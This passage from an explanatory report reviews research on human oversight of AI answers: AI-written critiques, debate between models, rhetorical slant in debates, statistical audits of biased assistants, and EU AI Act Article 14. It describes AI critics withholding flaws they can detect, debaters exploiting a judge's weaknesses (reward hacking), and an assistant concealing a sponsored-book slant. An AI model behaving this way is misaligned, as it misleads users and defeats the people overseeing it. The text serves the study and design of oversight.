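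The researchers also combined people's separate verdicts into majority votes, and report that accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Most of this gain came from reading the debate rather than from voting, since 61.3% of the individual verdicts in the same data were right. If three people were each right 61.3% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The votes could have fallen short of this because people shared the same errors, but with about 72 groups the difference could also be chance.

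### AI-written critiques

An AI critic can do some of the reader's searching for flaws, assuming that the critic mentions them and that the reader can tell a sound objection from a mistaken one.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a language model's critiques on summaries that people had written to mislead. OpenAI's labellers, who are paid to write and judge text, wrote honest summaries of one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting, and paired each with a second summary that had a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Other labellers, who had the original text, listed all the faults they could find. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

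Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the true gain could be from about 4 to 32 points. Even with the critiques, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, although they could have found every one from the text they were given.

Labellers assisted by critiques made more criticisms, both valid and invalid, but the share that were valid stayed about the same. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for labellers who worked alone. The average number of invalid criticisms rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. If critiques raised true and false flags by two-thirds each in the example of 1,000 answers, a single reader would catch about 7 slanted answers instead of 4 and flag about 80 fair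 ones instead of 49.

Critiques look more promising for omissions than this calculation suggests, because most of the model's criticisms were about something the summary had left out. A critic could point out that the hotel comparison omits the prices, but only if it had access to both hotels' listings and a reason to consider price important.

A critic may also fail to mention flaws it could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into their critiques. If the critic and the assistant are the same model, as in some of these tests, a slant from training could affect both.

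How much people rely on AI help also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This agrees with the experiments on explanations, where people benefited most from something they could check.

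Evidence can mislead people too if they expect the AI to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then had them check its long answers by doing research online. Some also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when they were wrong.

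In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which had answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two-sided explanations in their fact-checking experiment.

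Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that the combination probably did better because some people knew answers the model didn't. Those people could answer from their own knowledge and otherwise follow the model, without judging its arguments. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, and a traveller who knows neither hotel wouldn't have it.

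### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. It rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that a judge who couldn't find an error alone will recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer. Where there are two figures, the first is from before the judges heard any arguments.

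| Experiment | Questions | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Science fiction stories | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Science fiction stories | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | Science fiction stories | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o debaters | Claims about COVID-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
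| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 debaters | Science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited members of New York University's debate team, and some of the researchers also took part. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. GPT-4 was a poor debater that quoted less evidence than people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges did well even with a single AI adviser.

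The judges' mistakes show how a debate could help with slant. They gave the wrong verdict in about 25 of the 96 sessions with a single human adviser, and in 13 of those, a dishonest adviser had kept the key evidence from them. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring up such evidence. But judges still made about 24 mistakes in 154 debate sessions. In 11 of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in nine, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

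Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters, partly by generating 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most persuasive. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% after a debate. In further tests, AI judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers. Khan and colleagues caution that the results depend on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell.

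Debate seems to help less when people already have an opinion or can't check quotations against a single text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups became about seven percentage points more accurate after a debate. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after advice from a single adviser, and the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. When the single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

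The debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is also less impressive than it looks. They balanced each group so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. The single-adviser group began close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, but the debate group began lower, possibly by chance. A debate that only confused people could therefore have raised the group's accuracy to 50%. With 92 judges, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the group didn't clearly do better than guessing or than the single-adviser group, which finished at 48.8%.

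### Debates with slanted arguments

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories to test whether judges could see through rhetoric when both debaters kept to the facts, which none of the experiments above had tested. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told both to stick to the evidence in the story, then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, heavy with jargon or logically faulty, or to exploit first impressions. They rewrote the arguments of the culprit's accuser in some debates and the opponent's in others, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

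Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one AI judge in the intended direction and none in the other, so the result applies to rhetoric selected for its effect on AI judges.

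After giving their verdict, 30% of the people who had read a rewritten debate correctly identified the slanted side. This isn't far above the 22% in the review example, and some may have guessed correctly, since there were only two sides. The people who identified the slanted side had chosen it less often than other people had (48% compared with 63%). Recognising the rhetoric may have protected them, or people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

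Nobody can detect an 8.6-point shift from a single verdict. Liu and colleagues could detect it only because they gave different people different versions of the same debate and compared the results.

Almost all the tests of critiques and debate used tasks with a right answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. There is often no right answer to whether a response is slanted. If one model argued for the Alder and another for the Birch, the traveller would probably hear about the prices, which is an advantage over a single slanted answer. But the debate wouldn't settle whether the original comparison was unfair, because that depends on how much price ought to matter. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions.

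*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a similar warning. It used debates to train a model, with a weaker AI as judge, and this made the model less likely to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. But the paper predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions such as word limits, and it says results may differ for tasks involving value judgements or ambiguous correctness.

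### Comparing groups and auditing many answers

Groups can reveal a slant that most of their members miss. Suppose 100 people read the slanted hotel answer and another 100 read the fair one, with the same flag rates as before. The researchers would expect 22 flags against 5. The pooled flag rate is 13.5%, so the difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.22 - 0.05}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.135 \times 0.865 / 100}} \approx 3.5.$$

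A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 such comparisons. The company can therefore be confident that the two answers differ, even though 78 of the 100 readers saw nothing wrong with the slanted one. The eight-week field experiment detected a slight rise in suspicion in the same way.

Comparing what people choose with different assistants can reveal a slant even if every reader misses it. In the e-book experiment, people reported bias in the concealing assistant only slightly more often than in the neutral one (14.6% compared with 10.7%). A company would need about 1,100 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. But the concealing assistant raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 40.7%, and the company would need only about 180 people per assistant for the same chance of detecting that.

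The method requires a fair version of the answer. An auditor could write one for hotels by covering the same facts about both, but people may disagree about what a fair answer to a political question would contain. An auditor could also give the assistant the same two descriptions with the hotels' names swapped. If the assistant still favoured the Alder, the preference would have to come from the name. This test would miss an assistant that favours whichever hotel is more expensive.

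Auditors can also count features of the answers without recruiting readers. The persuading assistant in the e-book experiment discouraged people from ordinary books far more often than from sponsored ones, and counting across hundreds of conversations reveals that pattern. Even a much weaker preference shows up in a large enough sample. For example, an audit might assume that an assistant with no preference would put each of two hotels first half the time. If it found the Alder first in 240 of 400 answers, the result would be four standard errors from an even split.

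With this scheme, readers need to notice far less than with the others, but someone has to choose what to count and which subjects to examine. In the example of 1,000 answers, only 2% are slanted. If an auditor drew answers at random from that assistant and from a fair one, readers would flag 5.34% of the first set and 5% of the second. The auditor would need about 66,000 readings of each to detect that difference reliably. An auditor who suspected hotel recommendations and tested only those could find the slant with a few hundred readings. The auditor also needs to test the assistant that customers use, with the same system prompt and any personalisation.

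### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

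For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anybody acts on it. This check works best if the two don't make the same mistakes.

Most everyday assistants fall outside Article 14. A chatbot that compares hotels isn't high-risk under the Act, but one intended to influence how people vote is. A general assistant can also come under these rules if a company adapts it for a high-risk use. A business that repurposes another company's system in this way takes on the provider's obligations, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

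These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight categories of use that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment and education. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties themselves did not change. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

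Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum for how many problems they must catch. An overseer may not recognize an accurate but slanted answer as an anomaly, and would then have no reason to override it. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either, since noticing the AI's errors didn't reliably protect people in the medical-image experiments.

Providers could test their overseers before the duties apply by mixing answers with a known slant into the overseers' ordinary work, much as Saunders and colleagues did with misleading summaries. They could also include fair answers on the same subjects to measure false alarms.
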